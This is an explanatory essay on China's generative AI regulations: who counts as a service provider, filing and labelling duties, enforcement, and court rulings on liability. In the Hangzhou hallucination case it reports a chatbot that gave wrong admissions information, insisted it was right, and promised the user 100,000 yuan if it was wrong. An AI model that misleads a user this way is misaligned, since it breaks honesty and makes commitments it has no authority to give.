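# China's generative AI rules and the duties of service providers

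## Who counts as a service provider under the 2023 Measures

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services are a Chinese regulation on systems that generate text, images, audio, video and similar content. Seven government agencies issued them in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August 2023. They place legal duties on anyone who offers such a system to the public in mainland China, and they exempt research and development that does not reach the public. Many companies that fit the definition of "provider" also trained the model behind their service. Commentators often write that China regulates service providers rather than the companies that build models, but how far that is true depends first on who counts as a provider.

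The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, led the drafting of the Measures. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang recounts in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the CAC's predecessor belonged to the Communist Party's propaganda department. The CAC is still both a party organ and a government office, and draws its authority from a commission that President Xi Jinping chairs.

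Many parts of the 2023 Measures came from two earlier CAC regulations. The provisions on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 2022, were a response to public discontent over price discrimination by e-commerce platforms and the treatment of delivery workers, according to Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*. They introduced compulsory algorithm filing, which requires companies to give the regulator details of algorithms that can sway public opinion or mobilise people. The provisions on deep synthesis, the official term for deepfakes and other machine-made media, took effect on 10 January 2023. They already listed question-and-answer dialogue among their technologies, so they could cover chatbots before any rule named generative AI.

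The agencies had issued the deep synthesis provisions on 25 November 2022, days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published a draft regulation for generative AI on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. It adopted the final text at an office meeting on 23 May, with the agreement of six other agencies, according to the notice that opens its *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023). More than three years later, regulators were still filing services under these interim rules, and had filed 1,245 by 31 October 2026, according to the CAC's periodic notice of new filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

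### The definition and the exemption

In the English translation held by AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, Article 2 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) covers any use of generative AI "to provide services to the public" within mainland China, where those services generate text, images, audio, video or other content. It calls these "generative AI services". Article 22(2) defines providers as "organizations and individuals that use generative AI technology to provide generative AI services", and a phrase in brackets includes provision through "programmable interfaces and other means". A programmable interface, or API, lets one company's software call another company's model.

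Under the Interim Measures, whether someone counts as a service provider does not depend on who trained the model, how large it is or how much computing power went into it. Article 22(1) classes models as "technology", which providers use, and the Measures have no separate term for a model builder. Article 7 requires providers to use foundation models with lawful sources, so the drafters evidently expected some providers to get their models from others.

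The definition is also a little circular, which leaves it unclear whether every API is covered. Article 22 mentions interfaces, but Article 2 limits "generative AI services" to services offered to the public, and the Interim Measures do not define "the public". An interface open to any developer who registers looks public, but one that a lab sells to three banks may not be.

The third paragraph of Article 2 exempts industry associations, companies, research and teaching institutions, cultural bodies and other professional organisations that research, develop or use generative AI but "have not provided generative AI services to the (mainland) public". Translations differ on what is exempt. AGORA's version exempts organisations that have offered the public no such services, while Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* exempts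 the research, development and application themselves. Under AGORA's version, a lab with a public chatbot might lose the exemption for its unreleased models too. The Chinese sentence can be read either way, but the opening of Article 2 limits the whole regulation to services, which favours leaving unreleased work outside it.

Article 20 extends the Measures to services offered into mainland China from abroad, so a provider can be based anywhere. The CAC can have other bodies take "technical measures" against any of these services that break the rules.

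### From the April draft to the final text

The April draft, which the CAC issued alone, was stricter than the final Measures. In the English translation by Stanford's DigiChina project, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), draft Article 2 covers the research, development and use of generative AI products as well as services to the public. On that reading, the later exemption reversed the draft. Sun and Zeng, in *Unveiling China’s Generative AI Regulation*, consider the translation misleading because they read the Chinese as covering research, development and use only when the public is also served. The Chinese sentence supports them, so the final text spelled out a limit that the draft already implied. Companies still gained from the clarity, since Sun and Zeng could not tell from the draft whether a service licensed to one firm for in-house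 use would count.

The changes to the duties are easier to establish, because the two texts can sit side by side.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of output | Output must be true and accurate (Art. 4) | Effective measures to increase accuracy and reliability (Art. 4) |
| Training data | Ability to ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity (Art. 7) | Effective measures to increase these qualities (Art. 7) |
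| Security assessment and algorithm filing | Before any service to the public (Art. 6) | Only for services able to sway opinion or mobilise people (Art. 17) |
| Unlawful output | Retraining or similar steps within three months to prevent a repeat (Art. 15) | Prompt action, including retraining, with no fixed deadline (Art. 14) |
| Profiling of users | Ban on profiling from inputs and usage (Art. 11) | No such ban |
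| Real names | Real identity information from users (Art. 9) | No such rule |
| Misconduct by users | Suspension or termination, even for breaches of business ethics (Art. 19) | Illegal activity only, with warnings and restrictions as options (Art. 14) |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases where other laws are silent (Art. 20) | No fine of its own (Art. 21) |

Some of these deletions changed less than they seem to. Davis Wright Tremaine's *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* notes that the Cybersecurity Law may still oblige providers to check users' identities. The rewording on accuracy and training data changed more. Zhang reads it as a move from strict adherence towards a standard closer to negligence, under which a provider must take suitable steps but need not guarantee the result.

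Article 17 of the draft required providers to release information that affects users' trust and choices. The final Measures dropped this duty, though Asia Society describes it as binding. Article 19 of the final version instead requires providers to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors who ask.

### Why regulators aimed at services

Zhang finds a clear path dependence in the CAC's rules, starting with the State Council's 2000 measures on internet information services. More than 30 regulations on online content have followed. The CAC began including security assessments in its internet rules in 2017 and added the algorithm filing in 2021, so both tools were already available when ChatGPT appeared.

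Chinese regulators held companies responsible for the content on their services before the Interim Measures. In April 2018, Toutiao, a news app owned by ByteDance, temporarily disappeared from Chinese app stores for circulating inappropriate content. ByteDance blamed its recommendation algorithm, but the authorities made the company combine the algorithm with human oversight. This approach is natural for a regulator whose first concern is what people read and see. The Interim Measures go further than the older content rules, which separated producers of online content from the platforms that carry it. Article 9 gives providers the responsibility of content producers.

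The other part is industrial policy. The Fushun government's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, an official question-and-answer text on the regulation, includes a question about how the rules help generative AI develop. The reply first identifies generative AI services as the object of governance, then lists support for innovation in algorithms, chips and shared computing power.

Zhang links this to the economy of 2023, when growth was faltering, a crackdown on technology companies had wiped out more than a trillion dollars of market value, and American export controls were limiting access to advanced chips. She also notes that six more agencies signed the final text than the draft, and that the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress, which the science ministry oversees, was added to the list of legal bases. She concludes that officials who wanted growth had gained more influence than those who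 wanted tight control. She infers this from the text and its timing and cites no record of the bargaining, but the official explanation lends it some support. Content law explains well why the Measures regulate at the level of the service, but not why the drafters exempted research in Article 2, which the economic account explains better.

### Technical supporters and users

The deep synthesis provisions distinguish providers and users from "technical supporters", a category that can include companies upstream of the service. Article 23 of AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) defines supporters as organisations and individuals "that provide technical support for deep synthesis services". A model builder that sells to app makers fits this definition well.

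Supporters share some of the provider's duties. They must keep training data secure and follow the rules on personal information, and if their tool edits faces or voices, they must prompt users to get consent from the person concerned (Article 14). They must review their algorithms periodically and carry out security assessments of tools that generate faces, voices or material that might touch on national security (Article 15). Inspectors can call on them for technical help and data, and regulators can order them to suspend services and fix problems (Article 21). Penalties apply to both supporters and providers (Article 22). Only providers must review users' inputs and the resulting content, check real names, dispel rumours and label output.

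Supporters also have to complete the algorithm filing. AGORA's English translation is muddled on this point, but the clearer one at CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law, has supporters following the procedure that Article 19 sets out for providers. 解, 任 and 周 (2026) write in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a survey from the law firm Han Kun, that the duty applies to both supporters and providers if they can sway opinion or mobilise people.

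The Interim Measures dropped the deep synthesis provisions' category of technical supporter. They have only providers and users, and Article 22(3) defines users as those who "use generative AI services to generate content". A company can be both, for example when it calls a lab's model and offers the result to its own customers. The deep synthesis provisions remain in force, so a lab that sells API access may be a technical supporter under those provisions and a provider under the Interim Measures.

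### Five cases

A lab that runs its own chatbot for the Chinese public, as ByteDance does with Doubao, is a provider on any reading of the Measures. The distinction between provider and model builder does not matter in this case, because the same company is both. Running the model on the customer's phone does not exempt a service from the rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China counted three such services among the 133 that completed their filing in September and October 2026.

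A lab that sells API access is also a provider, even if it has no app, as long as the service counts as public. It is less clear whether a lab is covered when all its buyers are businesses. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine think that companies developing products for businesses may be exempt. In *A Practitioner's Guide To China's New Generative AI Reg*, Luo and Dan (2023) of the law firm Covington & Burling expected regulators to interpret "to the public" case by case. They thought the developer of a foundation model could be covered so long as the public in China uses the services. On that view, the lab's status depends partly on how its customers use the model, which the lab can restrict by contract but cannot always see.

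A start-up that builds a public app on that API is a provider even if it has trained nothing, because it uses generative AI technology to serve the public. If its app directly calls a model already on file, regulators allow a simpler process, in which the start-up registers with the local internet office instead of completing the full filing for generative AI services. According to the Guangzhou government's guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, registration does not require a security assessment report. By 31 October 2026, 955 apps and functions had registered. This process requires that someone has already filed the underlying model, which is good evidence that regulators expect to deal with both model filers and app operators. It is less clear what happens when the start-up retrains the model on its own data before launch, since it is then doing more than calling a filed model directly.

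The hardest case is a lab that only publishes model weights, the numerical values that anyone can download to run the model. Sun and Zeng asked whether a model "ready to download and install" was a service to the public under the draft, and the final text leaves this unresolved. Publishing weights probably does not count as such a service. Article 22 treats models as "technology" and defines providers as those who use the technology to offer a service, so the provider would be the company that hosts the model for public use. However, the words "other means" in Article 22 are open-ended, and Asia Society found no specific guidance for open-source developers and no distinction between them and companies that sell API access. A lab outside the Interim Measures could still be a technical supporter if deep synthesis services run on its model. Courts would decide separately whether it can owe compensation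 for harm.

The clearest exemption is for firms that use a model only internally. In *平衡与发展*, another Han Kun commentary, 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023) expected it to relieve many companies that had connected to generative AI services to make their own work more efficient. Luo and Dan, however, warned that the boundaries of internal use could blur. The exemption should hold if a bank's employees use a model to draft letters to customers, because the public receives generated text but has no access to a generative AI service. The bank should lose the exemption if it offers the same model through a chat window on its website. A firm's exemption also does not determine whether the lab that supplies its model is exempt, since the lab may be serving the public through other customers.

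Two companies can therefore be providers of what a consumer sees as one chatbot. Within days of the rules taking effect, Luo and Dan noted that the Interim Measures might cover both model developers and consumer-facing companies but did not specify how to divide the compliance burden between them. Companies were largely left to negotiate the division themselves. Sun and Zeng, writing about the draft, expected consumer-facing companies to use contracts to shift risk to the developers. Asia Society feared that powerful developers would instead use the contracts to shift responsibility to their customers, while withholding as trade secrets the details those customers need to comply.

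## What providers must do, and where their duties reach the model

A start-up that builds an app on another company's model can write its own user agreement and handle its own complaints, but it needs the model builder's help to retrain the model or tell an inspector where the training data came from. The Interim Measures place both kinds of duty on the provider, so the duties are harder to meet for providers that control less of the system.

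### Duties a firm can meet by running the service

The heaviest of these duties is the content producer's responsibility under Article 9. A start-up that uses a supplier's model must answer to regulators for the text that model generates. The start-up can reduce the risk by filtering user inputs and model outputs, which does not require access to the model's workings. Article 9 also makes providers responsible for the personal information they handle and requires them to sign service agreements with registered users.

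Inside Privacy (2023), Covington & Burling's blog, interprets the last of these duties as covering agreements with companies that deploy the service. On that reading, a lab that sells API access must have a contract with its business customers that sets out each side's rights and obligations. The Interim Measures do not specify what those rights and obligations must be, so a lab could comply with terms that leave most of the work to the customer.

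Providers must also disclose who their service is for and what its uses are, and take effective measures to keep minors from becoming over-reliant or addicted (Article 10). They must keep users' inputs and usage records confidential, collect no unnecessary personal information, and respond promptly when people ask to see, correct or delete their data (Article 11). Article 15 requires them to offer an easy way to complain, with a published procedure and time limits for replies.

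Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, remove it and report it to the authorities. If users are breaking the law with the service, the provider must respond with steps such as warnings, restrictions or suspension, keep records and report the violations.

### Duties that need control of the model

Article 14 also requires a provider that has removed illegal content to correct the fault through measures "such as" further training of the model. An app maker may be unable to retrain its supplier's model by itself. The words "such as" leave it some room to tighten its filters or change suppliers instead, but only the model's builder can change how the model itself behaves.

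Article 7 covers pre-training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data, and the later training that adapts it. Providers must use data and foundation models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal ground for using personal information. They must also take effective measures to make the data more accurate and diverse. If people label the data by hand during development, Article 8 requires clear labelling rules, spot checks and staff training. Article 4 also requires providers to prevent discrimination when they design algorithms and choose training data.

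All this work happens before launch, when the research exemption may still cover the lab. The exemption is of limited use to a lab that plans to launch, because Article 19 lets inspectors question a provider about the source, scale and types of its training data, its annotation rules and how its algorithms work. A lab that kept no records while exempt would have little to show them. Inspectors must keep commercial secrets confidential, which weakens a lab's case for withholding these details from the state. Article 19 doesn't give an app maker the right to demand the same details from its supplier.

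In 2023, Inside Privacy found it unclear how companies should apply the training-data rules during development, or what documents would satisfy a regulator. Two national standards in force since 1 November 2025 fill part of that gap. GB/T 45652-2025 sets security requirements for collecting, cleaning and using training data, and GB/T 45674-2025 does the same for annotation tools, rules and staff. The T in their numbers marks both as recommended standards, so they do not bind companies by themselves. They cover the work of building a model, so almost nothing in them would apply to a company that only calls someone else's model.

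### Clearance before launch

A provider must first work out whether Article 17 covers its service. In AGORA's translation, the article applies to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", but the Interim Measures define neither phrase. Inside Privacy, drawing on other Chinese rules, predicted that regulators would concentrate on services where the public can express opinions, such as forums, chat rooms, short videos and live streams. A chatbot that talks to one person at a time fits that list poorly. But the number of services that have gone through the Article 17 process suggests that regulators read these phrases broadly, so a company with a public chatbot would be unwise to assume that the article doesn't apply.

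A service covered by Article 17 needs a security assessment. The Interim Measures leave the method to other state rules, and much of the detail comes from TC260, a standards committee under the CAC. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) covers training data, the model and the provider's safety measures. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, describes it as the standard for the Article 17 assessment.

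An October 2023 draft of that document listed 31 risks in five categories. It also required companies to blacklist any training data source if more than 5% of its content was illegal or harmful, according to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*, a newsletter article on Chinese technology policy. The final version kept the draft's figures for the size of blocked-keyword libraries and test-question banks, but it let companies train on users' inputs without prior consent if they offered an easy way to opt out.

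The provider may then have to make two filings. For algorithm filing, the company enters the type of algorithm, its field of use and a self-assessment in an online system. Article 24 of the 2022 provisions on algorithmic recommendation gives it ten working days from the start of the service to do so. Service filing covers the generative AI service and the model behind it, and companies normally complete it before launch. Article 17 of the Interim Measures mentions only the security assessment and algorithm filing, but the Cyberspace Administration of China describes service filing as a requirement of the Measures. Providers apply for service filing through their local internet office, and the national office completes it.

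New local registrations, the lighter route for apps that call a filed model, now outnumber new service filings. In 2025, 446 services completed filing and 330 apps or functions registered, bringing the totals to 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) records another 48 service filings in January and February 2026, which brought the total to 796, a figure some accounts still give. In the first ten months of 2026, registrations grew by 520, to 955, and service filings by 497, to 1,245.

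An app that has launched must display the name of the model it uses, with its filing or launch number, in a prominent place or on the product's details page. Users and inspectors can then trace the app to its model, even if the model's builder doesn't deal with the public.

### The filed-model rule

TC260's 2024 document allows a company to offer the public a service based on another company's foundation model only if that model has been filed with the authorities. Geopolitechs notes that research and development are exempt. The document defines a foundation model as a deep neural network that is trained on a large amount of data for general purposes and that developers can adapt to many tasks.

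The rule is addressed to app makers, but it also affects model developers. A developer with no public product may want to sell API access to companies that have one. Those companies cannot lawfully launch on an unfiled model, so the developer must complete service filing or lose them as customers. Filing requires it to pass an assessment of its training data and model. The regulator does not need to decide whether the developer itself serves "the public", because its customers will insist on a filing number.

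Foreign model developers have less reason to comply. When the rule appeared, Geopolitechs warned that enforcing it would hurt the many Chinese start-ups then building on Llama 2, an American model with public weights. It also suggested that the government might be discouraging dependence on American models.

TC260's document has no legal force, but Geopolitechs explains that companies follow such papers because regulators use them in assessments. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It has the higher status of a national standard, though it too is only recommended. It was based on the 2024 document, according to a translator's note in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the English edition from CSET, a Georgetown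 University research centre, but that does not establish that it kept the filed-model rule.

Current practice is better evidence that the rule still matters. Under the CAC's notice of November 2026, local registration is available only to apps that call a filed model, so an app on an unfiled model would need its own service filing. App stores also check compliance. Huawei's store added a special review of service filings and labels during a 2026 enforcement campaign, according to The Beijing News' *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026).

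### Labels on generated content

Article 12 of the Interim Measures requires providers to label images, video and other output under the deep synthesis provisions. The detailed rules are in the *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (Labelling Measures), which the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued in March 2025. They took effect on 1 September 2025 together with GB 45438-2025, a technical standard on how to make the labels. The standard is mandatory (Inside Privacy, *China releases new labeling requirements for AI-generated content*, 2025).

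Article 3 of the Labelling Measures distinguishes two kinds of label. A visible label is text, sound or a graphic that users can clearly perceive in the content or the system's interface. A hidden label is in the file's data, where users will not easily notice it. Providers must use visible labels for the types of service that the deep synthesis provisions identify as likely to mislead the public, such as humanlike dialogue, cloned voices and altered faces.

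| Who | Duties under the Labelling Measures |
|---|---|
| Company whose service generates the content | Apply visible labels where required and keep them in files that users download, copy or export (Art. 4); put hidden labels in file metadata (Art. 5) |
| Platform that distributes content | Check metadata for hidden labels, add a visible notice to confirmed, possible or suspected AI content, and give users a way to declare it (Art. 6) |
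| App store | Ask developers whether their app generates content with AI and, if so, check their labelling materials (Art. 7) |
| User who posts the content | Declare that AI made it and use the platform's labelling function (Art. 10) |
| Everyone | Do not maliciously remove, alter, forge or hide labels, or supply tools for doing so (Art. 10) |

Under an exception in Article 9, a provider may supply content without a visible label if the user asks for it. The provider's user agreement must make the user's responsibilities clear, and the provider must keep logs for at least six months.

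The claim that China regulates providers rather than builders fits labelling better than any other duty. An app maker can add a caption or write metadata after the model produces its output, without the lab's help. Labelling is weakest for content that someone generates on a private computer with downloaded weights, because no provider is there to label it. The Labelling Measures then depend on users to disclose that the content is AI-generated and on platforms to detect it when they don't.

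Beijing's internet regulator reported that 68 major technology companies in the city had adopted both kinds of label by September 2026. It counted 597 billion items labelled at generation and more than 800 million labelled during distribution, according to MLex's *Douyin, Weibo among 68 Chinese tech companies adopting dual AI labels* (2026). These figures can't be used to calculate a compliance rate because they exclude unlabelled items.

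### Enforcement

The CAC began to enforce the Labelling Measures within three months. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals* (2025) records that in November 2025 the CAC announced warnings, correction orders and app-store removals for apps that lacked the required labels. TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026) reports that regulators then penalised users too, acting against 13,421 accounts in a campaign they announced in February 2026.

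On 28 April 2026 the CAC named three ByteDance products that had failed to label AI content effectively: Jianying, the Chinese version of the video editor CapCut; Maoxiang, an app for creating and talking to virtual characters; and Jimeng, which generates images and video. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the CAC found breaches of the Cybersecurity Law and of the rules on generative AI services and labelling. Local regulators summoned the operators, ordered them to correct the problems, issued warnings and penalised the staff responsible. Reuters noted that the CAC's statement gave no details of these penalties, and it did not list a fine on ByteDance.

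Regulators could have gone further. Under Article 21 of the Interim Measures, they can impose the penalties in the Cybersecurity Law and other statutes. Where those laws don't cover a violation, regulators can issue warnings, public criticism and correction orders, and then suspend the service if the provider refuses to make corrections or the case is serious. According to *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026), an amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026 with a new provision on AI and a maximum fine of 10 million yuan (about 1.5 million dollars) for serious violations. Suspension of a popular app would probably cost a company of ByteDance's size more than the fine.

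A wider campaign also began in April 2026, and its first target was models without the required service filing or registration. The Beijing News, citing a CAC statement, reported that by July regulators had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products. The total does not show how many involved missing filings. The campaign covered data as well as services. Regulators had nine open-source datasets taken down, and officials in Zhejiang province had companies improve the safety of their training data. DeepSeek, which builds its own models, added checks for manipulated samples when it collects and prepares data.

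The second stage of the campaign focused on false, violent and vulgar content and on harm to minors. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) carries the CAC's statement that the companies behind Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie were strictly vetting their raw training material. The CAC has an interest in presenting its campaign as a success, and the statement includes no test of how well the vetting worked. It does show that regulators hold chatbot companies responsible for their training data.

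### Guidance for builders

The AI Safety Governance Framework addresses developers more directly, but it is guidance and carries no penalties. TC260 released the first version in September 2024 and version 2.0 on 15 September 2025. Version 2.0 has more than 30 measures for the stages from research to use, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. For example, during research and development, developers should be able to return to an earlier version of a model.

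Version 2.0 also addresses dangers that the Interim Measures barely mention. It recommends keeping sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training data, and building "circuit breakers" that let people stop a system in extreme situations. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, consider Version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks from open-weight models, including defects that spread to every product built on a flawed model. They find the remedy unsatisfying because the framework only recommends that developers and others assess such flaws more thoroughly.

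Version 3.0 followed in September 2026. Mills reports that it covers risks across the life of a system, including weaknesses in open-source models, and has a separate mechanism for AI agents. The advice in these frameworks may later become binding. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards faster than the United States would, and they cite the labelling standards as a case where it had already done so.

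### How far the claim holds in administrative law

The Interim Measures direct their penalties at providers, but providers' duties extend to how their models are trained. ByteDance is responsible for Doubao's training data as well as its output, and its legal status as a provider does not exempt it from the first duty. A lab that sells only to app makers has a stronger argument that it is not a provider, but its customers need a filed model, and a service filing brings the lab's training under review.

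The claim is most accurate for a lab whose model never reaches the Chinese public. Under the Interim Measures, it can train a model of any size without a security assessment or service filing. Other laws still apply to its data, and it may owe a technical supporter's duties. A lab that only publishes weights is probably in a similar position, although the removal of the nine datasets suggests that regulators will act against open-source material they object to. China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026) reports that Zheng Ning, a law professor at the Communication University of China, was still calling in September 2026 for rules that clarify the responsibilities of developers, operators and users.

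## Who is liable when AI output causes harm

A person defamed by an AI app has to sue to get compensation, because they receive nothing when a regulator removes the app from a store. A regulator can punish a missing label or filing even if it harmed nobody, but a claimant must show harm, connect it to the defendant's conduct and usually prove that the defendant was at fault. A company that breaches the Interim Measures therefore doesn't automatically owe compensation, although a court may treat the breach as evidence of carelessness.

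China's Civil Code has three standards for deciding when a defendant must pay compensation, as Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*. Under ordinary fault liability, the claimant generally must prove that the defendant acted wrongly or carelessly. Under presumed-fault liability, the defendant must show that it was not at fault. Under no-fault liability, a defendant can owe compensation even if it was careful. Courts can apply the last two only where a statute provides for them. The choice of standard matters for chatbots because a careful company can still release a model that makes false statements.

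### The early cases

In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled against a company whose website offered chat and image generation. Users who asked for Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, got pictures very similar to the protected character. The company generated images by calling another firm's model through an API. The court still held the company liable for copyright infringement, ordered it to stop ordinary prompts from producing such pictures, and awarded 10,000 yuan. The court refused to order the removal of Ultraman material from the training data because the company had not trained the model.

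*China GenAI Litigation Update* (Ran, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the court found infringement without considering whether the company knew about the pictures or could have prevented them, and describes this as close to strict liability. The court considered fault only when it set the damages, and relied on administrative duties to do so. The company had no complaints channel, did not warn users about infringement and did not label the pictures.

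A second Ultraman case, in Hangzhou, concerned a platform that hosted LoRAs, small add-ons that adapt an image model to a particular character or style. Users had uploaded Ultraman pictures and trained the add-ons themselves. The court found no direct infringement by the platform, since users decided what to generate and whether to share it. To decide whether the platform was at fault for helping them, according to Ran and colleagues, the court considered the type of service, the fame of the character, how obvious the infringement was and how far it could spread, and the platform's profits and preventive measures. The platform had not taken reasonable care, so the court held it liable for contributory infringement and awarded 30,000 yuan. It rejected a demand that the platform delete every Ultraman image, because users might keep some for lawful private purposes.

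The best-known case on false output also comes from Hangzhou. In June 2025 a user asked a chatbot about university admissions and got wrong information about a campus. When he objected, the chatbot insisted that it was right, promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan, and the court dismissed the claim. The court announced on 29 December 2025 that the judgment had taken effect. Some accounts, such as Liang's for the law firm Gowling WLG, incorrectly date the decision to January 2026.

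The chatbot's promise to pay was not binding because an AI system has no legal personality and the company had not used the chatbot to express an intention to pay. *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (宋 and 王, 2026) reports that the court also refused to treat the chatbot as a product, since its output has no stable quality to inspect. The court applied ordinary fault liability and distinguished several duties of care. Providers must strictly review illegal content but need not guarantee that every answer is accurate. They must also warn users about the limits of the service and use safety measures that match industry standards, with higher standards for services such as healthcare or emotional companionship.

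The company had trained its own model, so the court did not have to separate a builder's care from a provider's. It accepted the model's completed filing and security assessment as part of the evidence that the company had been careful. The user had suffered no actual harm. The case did not settle what care a court would expect if a hallucination contributed to a vulnerable user's death, which 宋 and 王 ask.

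Providers have lost hallucination cases too. *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), an article in the Supreme People's Court's newspaper, contrasts the Hangzhou judgment with one that held a provider liable after its AI invented criminal charges. A false accusation can damage a person's reputation as soon as others read it, whereas the Hangzhou user lost nothing by reading a wrong answer that he could check.

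In China's first case on AI-generated voices, a court ordered a media company and an AI software developer to pay a voice artist 250,000 yuan for infringing her rights in her voice. China Daily reports that other defendants were not held liable because they had used the voice product unknowingly. The developer was held liable while companies downstream were not, which suggests that Chinese law does not burden only those who offer a service.

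### The Supreme People's Court sets a default

Chinese courts do not have to follow earlier judgments, and the two Ultraman courts had used different tests. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued its 24-article *Opinions on Adjudicating Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Court Opinions), which guides judges in applying existing statutes and creates no new law. Supreme People's Court Monitor's *The Evolving Relationship Between the National People's Congress & the Supreme People's Court* (2026) explains that the court chose a policy document over a formal judicial interpretation, which is meant to last and is often slow to draft. Lower courts will probably still follow the Court Opinions, and Zhao credits the document with significant practical authority.

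Under Article 3, liability depends on fault unless a statute provides otherwise. Judges should consider how and where the system was used, how autonomous and transparent it was, and how serious and widespread the harm could be. They should also consider what developers and providers did to prevent harm, what was technically possible, and how far the user could foresee and control the damage.

That list names developers separately. Under Article 2, courts are likewise to divide liability reasonably among developers, providers and users, considering how risk and control differ between general and specialised models and between open and closed ones. A developer can therefore face a civil claim even if it falls outside the Interim Measures.

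Under Article 4, a person can sue if someone trains a model on recordings of their voice without consent and generates a recognisable imitation. Article 6 is more permissive towards developers, who may generally train on personal information that is already lawfully public, within a reasonable scope, unless the person has clearly refused. If the training would significantly affect that person's rights, developers need whatever consent the law requires.

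### The notice rule and its exception

Article 7 covers output that harms someone's reputation, privacy or similar personal rights. It adapts a rule that China already applied to internet platforms. The victim sends the provider a notice with preliminary evidence and proof of identity. If the provider then fails to take timely measures, such as stopping the harmful output, it is liable for the damage. If a user deliberately prompted the model to produce the harmful output, that user is also liable, and the provider may have to block the prompts involved.

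The older rule was written for cases where someone had uploaded a file that the platform could delete. A chatbot may have no stored copy and may produce a slightly different answer each time. Sun Haoliang (2026) points out in *规则转译*, a commentary in the Legal Daily, that victims no longer have to supply a web address and that the remedy now includes stopping generation.

Zhou Jiahai, who heads the Supreme People's Court's research office, defended the rule on the grounds that output depends on training data, model parameters and the user's prompt, and that there is far too much of it for a provider to review in advance. Once a victim has complained, however, the provider knows what to look for. The Beijing News commentary *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* (2026) sums up his position as requiring companies to do everything they can, but no more.

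An internet service provider can be liable even if no one has complained. Article 1197 of the Civil Code makes a provider jointly liable if it knew or should have known that a user was infringing someone's rights through its service and did nothing. Lawyers call this the red flag rule, because it covers infringement too obvious to miss. The Court Opinions contain no separate article on this rule, but according to the court's newspaper, the committee of judges that approved them said courts could still apply it to AI companies.

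### Copyright and defective products

In copyright cases, according to *以人为本智能向善* (2026), another article in the court's newspaper, courts should consider the type of AI service, industry practice, the source of the training data, each party's part in the infringement, the measures it took and what it earned. They can then divide liability among the developer, the provider and the user. A user also infringes copyright if they knew or should have known of the earlier work and generated something substantially similar without an excuse such as fair use.

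These factors make it harder to follow the Guangzhou approach, in which the finding of infringement did not depend on the company's control over the model. The largest copyright risk for model builders is unresolved, because the drafters could not agree on whether training on copyrighted works is itself unlawful.

Under product liability, a producer is liable for harm from a defective product without proof of fault, and the Court Opinions apply this rule to AI products. Sun Haoliang takes "AI products" to mean physical products such as self-driving cars, and thinks generative AI normally falls under the fault rule, even in medicine and finance, where courts expect greater care. To decide whether a product is defective, courts consider its nature and purpose, its ability to learn by itself and how much control the user has over it.

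Chinese scholars disagree about where to draw this line. *人工智能产品责任的立法更新* (2024), a law article on reforming product liability, argues that a product need not be tangible and that AI-generated information can qualify. On that view, a patient harmed by a diagnostic model's wrong answer might not have to prove that anyone was careless. The Hangzhou court's reasoning and the Court Opinions support the opposite view for now.

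### Liability and control

At the press conference on the Court Opinions, Judge Li Jian, who heads the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property division, stated the general principle while discussing copyright. He said that companies cannot escape liability just because an AI generated the content, and that liability should match a party's control and duty of care. How this principle divides liability between builders and providers depends on the kind of fault involved.

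Suppose a model mixed up two people with the same name during training, and now generates the false claim that one of them, a doctor, was convicted of fraud whenever users ask about him. An app maker that calls this model can block questions containing the doctor's name, but questions about his hospital may still bring up the accusation. Only the model's builder can correct the model. Li's principle should protect an app maker that blocks what it can after a complaint, and direct the claim for the remaining harm to the builder.

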